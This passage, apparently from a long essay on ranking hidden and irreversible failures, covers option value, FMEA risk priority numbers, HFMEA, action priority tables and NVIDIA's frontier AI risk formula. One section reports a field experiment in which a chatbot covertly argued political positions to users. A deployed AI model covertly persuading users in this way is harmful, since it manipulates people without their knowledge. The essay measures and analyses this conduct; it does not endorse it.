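OpenAI doesn't seem to read its own criterion that strictly. It made AI self-improvement a separate category on the main list because the risk was distinct, plausible, new and "potentially irremediable", and it described the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration in capabilities. The two quoted phrases come close to describing both parts of insidiousness.

### What it is worth to be able to withdraw

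These rules treat irreversible harm as worse than other harm of the same size. Economists gave a precise reason for this in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth if left alone. If better information is coming, an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage, because whoever makes it can no longer act on that information. A planner who compares only the average gains and losses of acting now will miss this disadvantage and choose the irreversible option too often. Claude Henry independently reached much the same result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

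Suppose a company has a new model ready. Deploying it earns 10 now. After that it earns 10 more with probability 0.8, or loses 60 with probability 0.2 because the model has a harmful flaw. The company could instead wait, find out whether the model has the flaw, and deploy only if it doesn't. Waiting gives up the first 10, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

If the company can't withdraw the model, deploying is worth:

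10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = 6

This is positive, so a simple cost-benefit comparison would favour deployment, but waiting is worth more. If the company is certain to see the flaw and can withdraw the model before the loss occurs, the 60 drops out of the calculation and deploying is worth 10 + 8 = 18, far more than waiting. The flaw is equally likely and equally severe in both cases.

Being able to withdraw a model helps only if someone notices the flaw in time. Call the probability of that q, which is 1 − U with the deadline set just before the loss. Deploying is then worth:

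18 − 12(1 − q) = 6 + 12q

It beats waiting when 6 + 12q is more than 8, which means q must be more than 1/6. The ability to withdraw is worth 12 to a company that always notices the failure and nothing to one that never does.

The one-in-six threshold is low, but it depends heavily on the numbers in the example. If the loss is 120 instead of 60, deploying is worth −6 + 24q, and the company would need to notice the flaw more than 58 per cent of the time. Withdrawal may also prevent only part of the loss. If it prevents a share r, deploying is worth 6 + 12qr in the original example. A company that notices the flaw half the time, and can then prevent 30 per cent of the loss, gets 7.8 from deploying, slightly less than it would get from waiting. Raising either percentage enough would make deploying the better choice, and one may be much cheaper to raise than the other.

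The example assumes that waiting teaches the company as much as deploying would, which often overstates the value of waiting. RAND notes that models may operate differently in testing environments, and some flaws may show up only when a great many people use a model for purposes its developers never thought of. If waiting taught the company nothing, it would face the same gamble later without the first 10. With no way to withdraw, that gamble is worth 8 − 12 = −4, so the company would never deploy and waiting would be worth 0, compared with 6 for a permanent deployment. Waiting beats a permanent deployment only if it reveals the answer more than three-quarters of the time.

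A company that can't learn enough in the laboratory could deploy the model to a tenth of its users first. Suppose this earns 1 now, puts 6 at risk instead of 60, and reveals whether the model is sound before everyone else gets it. Even if the company can't undo the harm to the first group, the trial is worth 1 + 8 − 1.2 = 7.8, which is better than either deploying permanently to everyone or waiting without learning anything. But a trial this small could miss a faint harm, just as a single clinic could miss the 7 per cent overdose.

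## Whether insidiousness is already part of severity and likelihood

The calculations about withdrawing a model used only probabilities and amounts of harm. The chance of noticing the flaw and the share of the loss that withdrawal could prevent both changed the result, but neither needed a separate penalty. A sceptic could conclude that scoring insidiousness is unnecessary because a careful estimate of severity and likelihood already includes it.

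### The double-counting objection

The argument has three premises:

1. Risk is expected harm, meaning the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it does.
2. That harm includes everything the failure does until people correct it, and whatever remains afterwards.
3. Late discovery and difficult repair matter only because they add to that harm.

If all three are true, severity already covers both parts of insidiousness. If a team estimates the full harm and then adds points because the failure is hard to notice, it counts the same days of harm twice.

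The first premise can be challenged because some committees want to give a catastrophe more weight than its expected harm. But that is a reason to weight severity differently, and it applies to obvious catastrophes as much as hidden ones. (The extra value of a reversible choice is consistent with the premise, because expected harm reflects it once the calculation includes later decisions.) The third premise also holds up fairly well. For example, people may lose trust in a hospital that took three months to find a dose error, but lost trust is a harm that a team can add to the total.

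The second premise is the weak one. It describes what raters should include in severity, and they may not include it.

### What the standards for devices and drugs say

The main risk standard for medical devices supports the sceptic's view. *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), usually known as ISO 14971, is published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines risk as a combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, and risk estimation as assigning values to those two things. Neither definition mentions detection. ISO confirmed the standard in March 2025, so it is still current.

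The probability in that definition is the probability of harm, which is lower than the probability of a fault. ISO (2020) notes in its guidance on applying the standard that a fault doesn't always create a hazardous situation, and a hazardous situation doesn't always lead to harm. The standard therefore lets manufacturers split the probability of harm into P1, the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2, the probability that it leads to harm.

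Suppose a drug pump runs too fast in 10 of every 1,000 treatments, and a nurse catches 95 per cent of these cases before the patient comes to harm. P1 is 1 per cent and P2 is 5 per cent, so the pump harms one patient in 2,000. P2 already includes the nurse's check, so a team that multiplied by the 5 per cent again would get one patient in 40,000, which is twenty times too low. Double counting can therefore make a failure that is usually caught look much too safe, as well as making a hidden one look too dangerous.

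FMEA avoids this by giving probability a different meaning. *Risk Analysis*, an article in the device-industry trade magazine MD+DI, explains that adding a detectability factor changes the probability term to the chance of a hazardous condition before anyone detects it. Combining that probability with detectability gives the probability of harm again. The two-factor and three-factor methods can therefore agree, as long as nobody combines the probability from the two-factor method with the detection rating from the three-factor method.

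The equivalent guideline for drugs seems at first to take the opposite view. *Quality Risk Management* (2023), also called Q9(R1), comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators and manufacturers. The guideline says that some risk tools, including an extension of FMEA with the usual three ratings, also use detectability to estimate risk.

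But ICH defines risk in the same two-part way as ISO, although the two texts differ about which tools a company may use. ICH also comes close to stating the objection when it says that even in methods with no separate detection factor, detection controls "can reduce the probability of occurrence of harm".

ICH is less consistent about what is being detected. Its glossary defines detectability as the ability to discover a hazard, but its section on risk analysis calls it the ability to detect the harm. If a factory finds a contaminated batch before shipping it, no patient takes the drug, so detection lowers the likelihood of harm. If doctors notice that patients are falling ill and the factory recalls the rest of the batch, detection lowers the severity. A single detectability score could refer to either kind of detection, and a team that doesn't say which may count it in both likelihood and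 severity.

The objection also applies to AI, with little change. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes the same two-part definition from an older ISO guide. It defines AI risk by the likelihood of events that AI causes or worsens and the potential severity of their outcomes.

### A formula for expected yearly loss

Writing out the full harm shows where insidiousness enters. Suppose a failure does h harm a day while it runs. People take Tn days to notice it and another Tc days to correct it, so by then it has done h × (Tn + Tc). Some harm may continue after that, and repairs cost something. Call the total of these R. If the failure happens r times a year, the expected yearly loss is:

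L = r × [h × (Tn + Tc) + R]

The formula accounts for difficulty of noticing through Tn, and for difficulty of reversing mainly through R. Here R is an amount of harm, in the same units as h, whereas in the earlier formula for reversal R was a share. R should include only what comes after the correction, or the formula would count some harm twice. R can be negative if a repair undoes harm already in the total, as a refund does.

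An invented supermarket chain uses an AI model to order its stock. Once a month the ordering system goes down for a day, and the chain loses $100,000 in sales. Everyone notices at once. About once a year, an update makes the model order slightly too much fresh food, and the chain throws away an extra $20,000 of it every day. Shops always waste some food, so nobody notices for 190 days, and engineers need another 10 days to find and fix the cause. By then the chain has signed supply contracts based on the inflated orders, which cost it another $1 million.

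| In thousands of dollars | Outage | Over-ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year (r) | 12 | 1 |
| Harm per day (h) | 100 | 20 |
| Days until corrected (Tn + Tc) | 1 | 200 |
| Harm that remains (R) | 0 | 1,000 |
| Daily harm × frequency | 1,200 | 20 |
| Total harm per failure | 100 | 5,000 |
| Expected yearly loss (L) | 1,200 | 5,000 |

The over-ordering costs about four times as much as the outage, but a committee that multiplied daily harm by frequency would give the outage a score sixty times higher. Most of the difference comes from the 200 days, which account for $4 million of the $5 million.

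The formula multiplies averages, so it overstates the loss if people notice larger failures sooner. Suppose half of the bad updates waste $10,000 a day for 300 days and the other half waste $30,000 a day for 100 days. The averages are still $20,000 and 200 days, so the formula gives a loss of $4 million per update, but each update actually wastes $3 million. The formula also treats R as fixed, although the chain would probably have signed fewer bad contracts if someone had noticed after a month.

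### When the objection holds

If severity means total harm per failure, the objection is right. The chain would score the two failures at $100,000 and $5 million, multiply by frequency, and rank them correctly without a third score. Adding one would distort the result. With FMEA detection ratings of 1 for the outage and 9 for the over-ordering, the products would be 1,200 and 45,000, so a failure about four times as costly would look nearly forty times as bad.

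If severity means harm per day, the objection fails, because nothing else in a two-score ranking records how many days the failure lasts.

The objection also usually fails when raters score one occurrence. Suppose the model places 500 oversized orders a day, each wasting $40 of food. A rater who looks at one order sees a trivial loss, and a bad update that happens once a year seems a trivial risk. The rater could instead treat every oversized order as a separate failure. Over 200 days, 100,000 orders at $40 each come to $4 million, which is the right figure for the wasted food but leaves out the contracts. This method works only if someone later counts the orders that went unnoticed.

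The published scales leave a lot of room for such mistakes. ISO defines severity as a measure of the possible consequences of a hazard, but gives no unit or time period. It requires manufacturers to record how they categorise severity, and that record would be a sensible place to specify that severity means the total harm done until the failure is corrected.

A severity scale from ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation, is closer to scoring one occurrence. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, a study of how a teaching hospital in Sri Lanka dispensed medicines, reproduces the scale. A moderate effect is one that causes some loss of performance and may increase the level of care, for instance by lengthening a hospital stay. That definition covers what happens to a patient, but doesn't cover how many patients the failure reaches before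 anyone stops it. The lowest severity score, 1, is for a failure that "is not noticeable and does not affect the patient or process". A failure has to meet both conditions, but a hurried rater who can't see any effect could easily give a hidden failure a 1. Its severity score would then be lower because it was hard to notice.

So a team has two consistent options. It can estimate total harm and leave detection out of the multiplication, or it can score daily harm and record the duration and the remaining harm separately. The first looks simpler, but anyone who wants to question the estimate of Tn can't see it in a single severity score.

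### Unseen failures and the likelihood estimate

Even a team that scores total harm correctly can get the likelihood wrong, because its incident log leaves out the failures that nobody noticed. If people notice a share d of the failures, dividing the number they see by d corrects for this on average:

estimated failures = failures seen / d

Three failures seen in a year at a detection rate of 10 per cent imply about 30.

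The estimate of 30 is rough because it is based on a count of only three, which could arise by chance from a true number anywhere between about 6 and 88. The detection rate is also uncertain. If it were 5 per cent instead of 10, the estimate would double to 60. Measuring the rate requires separate methods, such as planting known faults. Even with this wide margin, 30 is a better estimate than 3.

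The bias is a particular problem for AI because developers have little other evidence. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply a method from nuclear power and spaceflight to general-purpose AI. They warn that testing gives only limited insight into the true distribution of latent risks. They also recommend estimating likelihood in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because exact figures would be misleading. Many errors are too small to matter in bands that wide, but detecting only 10 per cent of a failure's occurrences is enough to put it in the wrong band.

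This correction belongs in the likelihood column, and once a team has changed 3 to 30, it shouldn't raise the failure's rank again for being hard to see. But the team needs an estimate of d to make the correction, and nobody else can check the correction unless the team wrote d down. This is a reason to record how hard the failure is to notice, but not a reason to multiply by that difficulty.

When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, ISO guidance offers the fallback of judging acceptability by severity alone. This avoids the bias in likelihood but puts more weight on the severity score, so if a team left the 200 days out of that score, nothing would correct the mistake. Although ISO leaves detection out of its definition of risk, the same guidance tells manufacturers to analyse complaints and other reports for trends "that could otherwise go undiscovered".

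### Choosing between detection, prevention and recovery

Two failures with the same expected loss can need very different spending. The supermarket chain could try to halve any of the four causes of its losses, and the savings would be:

| Yearly saving, in thousands of dollars | Outage | Over-ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the number of failures | 600 | 2,500 |
| Halve the time to notice | 0 | 1,900 |
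| Halve the time to correct | 600 | 100 |
| Halve the harm that remains | 0 | 500 |

Everyone already knows about the outage, so better monitoring would not reduce the loss from it. Faster repairs would prevent half of that loss but hardly any of the loss from over-ordering.

Prevention looks best in both columns because halving the number of failures always halves the loss, but the table leaves out how much work each measure takes. Preventing bad updates may take months of testing, whereas an analyst could compare each shop's waste with the previous year's in an afternoon. If regular comparisons cut the time to notice from 190 days to 10, they would save $3.6 million a year, which is more than the chain would save by halving the number of bad updates. The chain would not have learned this from a severity score of $5 million.

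Some practitioners think that detection belongs only at this stage. Marley, a poster on the quality-management forum Elsmar, argues that detectability should stay out of the risk score because it is either a mitigation or its own failure mode, such as failing to notice that a meter reading has passed its limit. ICH likewise lists better detectability among the ways to control a risk. This is a sound position for a team that ranks by total harm. The team would still need to estimate how long each failure goes unnoticed, but it would use the estimate to choose controls rather than multiply it into the risk score.

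### Fears that no evidence could disprove

A separate score is easy to abuse. Someone who believes that a model is secretly doing harm can explain the lack of reports by saying that the harm is hard to notice, then use the same lack of reports to justify a high score, so each month without reports seems to strengthen the case. Correcting for unseen failures by dividing the number seen by the detection rate doesn't help when both are zero, because 0/0 could be any number.

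If people have any chance of noticing a failure, a lack of reports is evidence that it isn't frequent. Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance of noticing each failure, independently of the others. If 30 failures happened in a year, the chance that nobody noticed any of them would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. A year without a report is therefore fairly strong evidence against 30 failures. It is much weaker evidence against 5 failures, which would all go unnoticed 59 per cent of the time.

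So anyone who wants a high score for a hidden failure should name a check that could find it and estimate how often that check would succeed. If no existing check could find it, they need other evidence that the failure happens, such as a laboratory test that produces it. A high score alone also shouldn't put a failure near the top of the ranking. The formula for yearly loss prevents this because a failure that does no harm has an L of zero, however long it goes unnoticed. ECRI's rule gives less protection because it allows a preventable hazard onto the list purely for being difficult to recognise.

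### Covert persuasion

Hidden failures can also do little harm. A chatbot that quietly argues for a political position in ordinary conversations seems to belong at the top of a ranking, since users would struggle to notice it and could not easily return to their earlier opinions.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people in a preregistered field experiment (they published their plan before collecting the results). They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

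Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Ranking the two by how hard they are to notice would put the weaker one first. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they assign people to openly persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users in ordinary life.

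The experiment doesn't show that secrecy makes an argument weaker. The covert chatbot had to wait for its users to mention the policy, while the open one had a whole conversation about it, so the open one's users probably heard much more argument. A covert campaign on a subject that people raise every day might do better. Even an effect of one percentage point would amount to 100,000 people among ten million users, and no individual conversation would look unusual.

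The method is as useful as the result because it can detect persuasion that no user notices. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, published a week earlier, noted that AI is highly persuasive in studies but that there is no evidence of it persuading people outside them. Someone worried about covert persuasion could answer that a successful covert campaign would also leave no such evidence. Velez and colleagues could settle the matter, at least for one policy and one chatbot, by comparing people who had received the covert arguments with people who hadn't.

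## Rules for combining the scores

The supermarket chain could rank its failures by expected loss because it knew how often each one happened, how much it cost per day and how long it lasted. Most teams lack these figures. They instead rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, so they need a rule for combining the three ratings into a single ranking.

The choice of rule matters most when a mild failure is hidden and a severe one is easy to see. Suppose a factory makes drug pumps, and inspectors check every pump before it leaves. One pump in 80 has a scratched casing, and the inspectors miss a quarter of the scratches. One pump in 80 also has a fault that would kill a patient, but the inspectors miss only one in 10,000 of those faults. The factory gives the scratch a severity of 2 and the fatal fault a severity of 10. Both get a 6 for occurrence. The factory scores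 detection on a scale from radiotherapy by Huq and colleagues, on which the scratch gets a 10 and the fatal fault a 1.

### Multiplying the ratings

FMEA's usual rule gives the scratch an RPN of 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 and the fatal fault an RPN of 10 × 6 × 1 = 60, so the factory would work on scratches first.

The rule also produces strange ties. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, the statistician Donald Wheeler (2011) compares two failures based on the rating criteria in the car industry's FMEA manual. One makes a vehicle unsafe without warning, affects about one vehicle in three, and has a moderately high chance of detection at the design stage (10 × 9 × 4). The other spoils the fit and finish of about one vehicle in three, and nobody can detect it at the design stage (4 × 9 × 10). Both score 360 out of a possible 1,000, which is higher than the scores of 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations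 of ratings.

Ties are common because those 1,000 combinations produce only 120 different products. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) summarise this and other objections by the engineer John Bowles. An RPN of 60, 72 or 120 can each come from 24 different combinations. The products also leave 88 per cent of the range from 1 to 1,000 empty, since no multiple of 11 or any larger prime can occur. The values thin out towards the top, where the highest is 1,000 and the next is 900. Bowles calls the method "seriously flawed" in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005).

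The objection about gaps is the weakest of these. A ranking uses only the order of the numbers, so it doesn't matter that nothing can score 950. Ties are also harmless if the tied failures are equally urgent. Wheeler's tie is absurd because the ratings that went into it are not quantities.

Severity, occurrence and detection ratings are ordinal. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 4 to 5 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Wheeler compares the ratings with temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, whose ratios are meaningless even though their steps are equal, because zero is arbitrary. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

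If the pump factory switches from the radiotherapy scale to the intensive care scale of Yousefinezhadi and colleagues, the scratch's detection rating drops from 10 to 3 and its RPN to 2 × 6 × 3 = 36. The fatal fault still gets a 1 for detection and scores 60, so it moves to the top, even though the pumps and inspectors haven't changed. Both scales put the two failures in the same order for detection, which is all an ordinal scale measures, but the resulting RPNs rank them in opposite orders.

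Bowles also objects that raising a rating by one point can change the product by very different amounts. With severity listed first, ratings of 3, 8 and 8 multiply to 192, and so do ratings of 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second. This would be correct if the ratings were real quantities, because going from 3 to 4 is an increase of a third and going from 8 to 9 is an increase of an eighth. But the difference is arbitrary for ratings, since the step from 8 to 9 may be the one that separates an injury from a death.

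A shorter scale doesn't help. One of Wheeler's clients rated everything 1, 3, 6 or 9, which gave 64 combinations but only 16 products. A reader who replied to Wheeler's column offered a more practical defence, that FMEA textbooks already tell teams to look at every failure with a very high severity, whatever its RPN. That rule would catch the fatal pump fault, but only by overriding the multiplication, and the scratch would still rank above every moderately severe failure with an RPN below 120.

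### When the ratings stand for probabilities and costs

Another reader offered a better defence of multiplying the ratings. Published scales tie occurrence and detection ratings to probabilities, and a team could express severity as a cost. The product would then be an expected cost, so multiplying would be correct.

This is true of the probabilities and costs, but not of the ratings that represent them. The American car industry's occurrence scale, reproduced in iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference*, gives a 5 to a failure that happens once in 400 times and a 10 to one that happens once in two. The rating doubles while the failure rate rises 200-fold. Suppose two equally severe failures have these occurrence ratings and the following detection ratings on the radiotherapy scale.

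| | Occurrence | Detection | Product of ratings | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 10 (1 in 2) | 2 (0.2% missed) | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Second failure | 5 (1 in 400) | 4 (1% missed) | 20 | 1 in 40,000 |

The ratings make the two failures equal, although the first gets past the checks forty times as often.

Scales like these behave more like logarithms, which should be added. If every step on every scale multiplied the harm or the probability by the same factor, a team could add the three ratings and get a sound ranking. But the published steps are too uneven for that. On the car industry's scale, the rate rises tenfold between ratings 1 and 2 but only by 50% between 9 and 10.

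So a team that knows the probabilities and costs should multiply those and leave the ratings out. If the pump factory values a death at $10 million and a scratch at $100, the fatal fault costs it:

1/80 × 1/10,000 × $10,000,000 = $12.50 a pump

The scratch costs 1/80 × 1/4 × $100, or about 31 cents a pump. The fatal fault costs forty times as much, though its RPN was half the scratch's. The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a death, and the reader who proposed the method conceded that exact figures are far easier to get in theory than in practice. He suggested calculating optimistic, likely and pessimistic versions, which is sensible and at least shows which guess the ranking depends on.

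Even with true quantities, multiplying by the chance of missing a failure assumes that a failure does no harm once somebody notices it. This is nearly true of a pump that inspectors pull off the line. It is false of the lost hospital records, which injured a patient although the chance of missing the failure, and so the product, was close to zero. A complete calculation has to include both outcomes:

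expected cost = P(failure) × [U × cost if missed + (1 − U) × cost if noticed]

Here U is the chance that nobody notices in time. The second harm is large whenever a failure is hard to reverse, and the risk priority number (RPN) has no rating for reversibility.

### Ordering by severity first

Wheeler's own proposal uses no arithmetic. A team rates each failure from 1 to 5 on the three scales, writes the ratings as a three-digit code with severity first, occurrence second and detection last, and sorts the codes from highest to lowest. Each of the 125 combinations gets its own code. Only the order of the ratings within each scale matters, so relabelling a scale in the same order can't change the ranking.

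Halving the pump factory's ratings and rounding up gives 531 for the fatal fault and 135 for the scratch, so the severe visible failure now ranks far above the mild hidden one. This order would hold even if the inspectors caught every fatal fault and no scratches, because detection only breaks ties between failures whose other two ratings are the same.

Breaking ties is sometimes enough. The lost records and the wrong radiotherapy dose were equal on likelihood and on severity per day, so the code would put the dose error first. But if the committee had rated the lost records one step more severe, the three months in which nobody noticed the dose error would not have affected the ranking. One reader of Wheeler's column raised a similar problem with the ten-point version by asking whether 799 or 811 is the higher risk. The code ranks 811 higher, though a failure coded 799 is only one step less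 severe and is near the top of the scale for both frequency and difficulty of detection.

Putting severity first is therefore sound for a team that scores total harm, but the code is worse than multiplying the scores for a team that scores daily harm. Multiplying at least lets a high detection rating raise the rank of a failure that goes unnoticed for months.

A compromise is to sort failures into severity classes, then rank them by RPN within each class. Another reader of the column used three classes: 9 and 10 for injury or death, 4 to 8 for dissatisfied customers, and 1 to 3 for effects that customers barely notice. This prevents a scratch from outranking a fatal fault. The RPNs are still as arbitrary within a class, but a ranking mistake there usually matters less.

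In *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, Franceschini and Galetto (2001) let a team decide how important each rating is. They object that the RPN treats ratings of 8, 1 and 1 as equal to 2, 2 and 2. In their main method, if all three ratings matter equally, a failure's priority is its lowest rating. The fatal pump fault gets a 1 and the scratch gets a 2, so the scratch still ranks first.

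If the factory makes severity fully important, occurrence half as important and detection unimportant, a low occurrence rating reduces a failure's combined score less, and a low detection rating doesn't reduce it at all. The fatal fault then gets a 6 and the scratch a 2. The method needs no multiplication, but it assumes that a 6 for severity represents the same degree of danger as a 6 for occurrence or detection, which the order of ratings within each scale can't establish.

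### The car industry's action priority table

Carmakers were FMEA's best-known users, and they have moved away from the RPN. In a 2012 manual, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, advised against using the RPN as the main way to assess risk and called fixed RPN thresholds for action "not recommended" (AIAG, 2012). In June 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, released a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a new method called action priority (AIAG, 2019; VDA QMC, 2023). The engineering standards body SAE International added the method to its own FMEA standard, *J1739* (2021), though teams that follow that standard may still use the RPN.

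Action priority is a lookup table. A team looks up a failure's severity, occurrence and detection ratings and reads off High, Medium or Low. High means the team must take action or document a strong reason why existing measures are enough. Medium means it should do one or the other, and Low requires neither. The excerpt below, from Barsalou's *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022), covers very mild and very severe failures.

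| Occurrence | Severity 2–3, detection 1–4 | Severity 2–3, detection 5–10 | Severity 9–10, detection 1 | Severity 9–10, detection 2–4 | Severity 9–10, detection 5–6 | Severity 9–10, detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Low | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | Low | Low | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Low | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High |
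| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The scratch gets a Low and the fatal fault a High. A failure with a severity of 2 or 3 can never reach High, however hard it is to detect, and it reaches Medium only if it is also very frequent. The detection rating makes no difference for more than half of the 100 possible pairs of severity and occurrence ratings. But a very severe failure with an occurrence of 2 or 3 goes from Low to High as it gets harder to detect.

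This treats hidden failures more defensibly than the RPN does, because people chose the result for each combination instead of calculating it. It is still coarse. Wheeler's unsafe vehicle and his cosmetic flaw are both rated High, so a team with time for only one of them needs another way to choose.

The bottom row is more worrying, because a failure rated 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 10 for detection gets a Low priority. That is right if the failure can't happen. But a team may also give an occurrence rating of 1 to a failure nobody has ever seen, and people would hardly ever see a failure rated 10 for detection. Raising the occurrence rating to 2 takes the priority straight from Low to High, so the table is most sensitive to the occurrence estimate when that estimate is least reliable.

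Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings to test whether the new method saves work. About 32 per cent came out High, while 51 per cent had an RPN of at least 100, a threshold that some textbooks recommend. A team that also acted on Medium failures would have to deal with 53 per cent, so the method saves work only if the team leaves those failures alone. The simulation used every rating equally often, which no real FMEA does. A factory with mostly mild failures would have fewer rated High, and a carmaker's brake department would have more.

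### Detectability as a yes-or-no question

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) adapted FMEA for healthcare as HFMEA. According to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)*, the method replaces the RPN with a hazard score and moves detectability into a decision tree.

The hazard score covers only severity and probability. A team rates each from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two ratings, so the score runs from 1 to 16. The team then answers the four questions in the *HFMEA Decision Tree* (2003) for each failure.

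1. Is the hazard score 8 or higher? If so, the team skips to the third question.
2. If the score is lower, is this step a single point weakness, meaning one so critical that its failure alone could cause an accident? If it isn't, the team stops.
3. Does an effective control already exist? If it does, the team stops.
4. Is the hazard so obvious that it doesn't warrant a control? If it is, the team stops. Otherwise the team goes on to plan a remedy.

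The scratch drops out at the second question. A failure with the lowest severity can't score more than 4, even if it happens constantly and nobody sees it. The fatal pump fault passes the first question if it is at all common, but drops out at the third because the inspectors are an effective control. Without inspectors, the fault would go on to a remedy unless it was obvious to the nurse setting up the pump.

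In HFMEA, the team considers detectability last and can use it only to take a failure off the list. Unlike in ECRI's rule, being hidden does not raise a failure's priority. A team that has underestimated the probability of a hidden failure may drop it before reaching that step. Suppose the team scores a catastrophic failure as remote because the log contains no cases. The hazard score is then 4, and the failure stays under consideration only if the team judges it a single point weakness. This test is useful because a team can apply it from a diagram of the process, without knowing how often anything has gone wrong. The radiotherapy clinic where staff typed in the dose setting by hand and nobody checked the entry would have had to identify that step as a single point weakness.

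The last question is risky when a failure is severe but easy to see. Nobody could overlook the loss of a hospital's electronic records, so a hurried team might decide that the failure needs no control. The question makes sense only if "obvious" means that people will see the hazard early enough to avoid the harm.

### NVIDIA's formula for AI

Few AI companies have published a formula that scores how hard a failure is to notice. The chipmaker NVIDIA has, in Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. The version that applies from August 2025 appears to be the current one. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time, but it wanted a process that could handle them. The formula is:

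risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Simkin and colleagues call the first bracket severity and the second observability. The lowest possible score is 1 and the highest is 64.

| Term | Values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
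| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The severity bracket doesn't include the size of the harm. A permanent, instantaneous fault that puts every reply in the wrong font gets the same severity as one that gives every patient the wrong dose. NVIDIA partly makes up for this in an earlier step, which assigns each model to one of five risk categories based on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A healthcare model ranks above a retail model and gets closer oversight. But two faults in the same healthcare model share a category, so the formula can still give a harmless fault the same score as a fatal one.

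A mild hidden failure can therefore score higher than a serious, obvious one. A model that slightly misdates old documents scores 3 × 2.5 × 4 = 30 if the fault has a frequency of 3 and is permanent, gradual, latent and random. A model that abruptly cuts off a hospital's systems for an hour, just as often and always in the same well-known circumstances, scores only 3 × 2.5 × 1 = 7.5, because the fault is transient, instantaneous, easily detectable and localised.

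Accounting for speed of onset makes some hidden failures score too low. A permanent, latent, localised fault with a frequency of 3 scores 3 × 4 × 2.5 = 30 if it is instantaneous, but 3 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 18.75 if it is gradual. The lower score can be justified on the grounds that slower hazards give people time to intervene, which is why Simkin and colleagues recommend slowing hazards down. But people can't use that time if they don't know that anything is wrong, and gradual harm is often harder to notice than sudden harm, as with the 7 per cent radiotherapy overdose. The formula would treat such cases better if gradual onset lowered the score only for faults that someone was likely to notice as they developed.

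The low value for localised faults has a similar weakness. A fault that affects only one topic or group of users is predictable once people know about it. Until then, a good average score can hide it, and Simkin and colleagues themselves point out that aggregate benchmark results don't reliably show where a model is weak.

The document's worked example has a more basic problem. It concerns a model that could spread disinformation, and gives the risk as 49 before any controls and 5 afterwards. The formula can't produce 49. Each bracket is the sum of two values from 0.5, 1 and 2, so it must equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. Doubling both brackets gets rid of the fractions and makes the total four times as large:

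4 × risk = frequency × (2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 8) × (2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 8)

For a risk of 49, the left side would be 196, which is 2 × 2 × 7 × 7. Frequency is at most 4, and none of the numbers on the right is a multiple of 7, so no choice of values can produce a score of 49. The nearest possible score is 48, and the next is 64. The example appears in a template, so the 49 may be only a placeholder.

The nonprofit SaferAI made other criticisms in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), which assessed twelve AI companies. It found it unclear how NVIDIA scores each term. It also found no explanation of why the controls reduce the risk from 49 to 5, or why 5 is acceptable, since NVIDIA sets no limit on the risk it will tolerate. The framework leaves out loss of control without giving a reason. SaferAI did commend NVIDIA for breaking severity down and for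 adding observability to the usual two factors.

Their question about the fall to 5 is a good one even if the starting score is corrected to 48. Of the example's three controls, blocking toxic prompts reduces the frequency, limiting how fast people can use the model slows the onset, and an invisible watermark makes the output easier to detect. Duration and predictability don't change, so the score can fall from 48 to 5 only if frequency falls from 4, the highest value, to 1, the lowest. Blocking toxic prompts would have to turn a high probability of disinformation into a very low one, and the example includes no evidence that it can.

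## What AI risk surveys, incident databases and reporting laws record

Despite its faults, NVIDIA's formula scores a failure higher if it is hard to detect, which few of the sources people use to rank AI risks do. Expert surveys, incident databases and the reports that companies must file by law contain a good deal about how much harm AI does, but very little about how long a failure ran before anyone noticed it or how much of the damage remained.

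### The MIT survey of 272 experts

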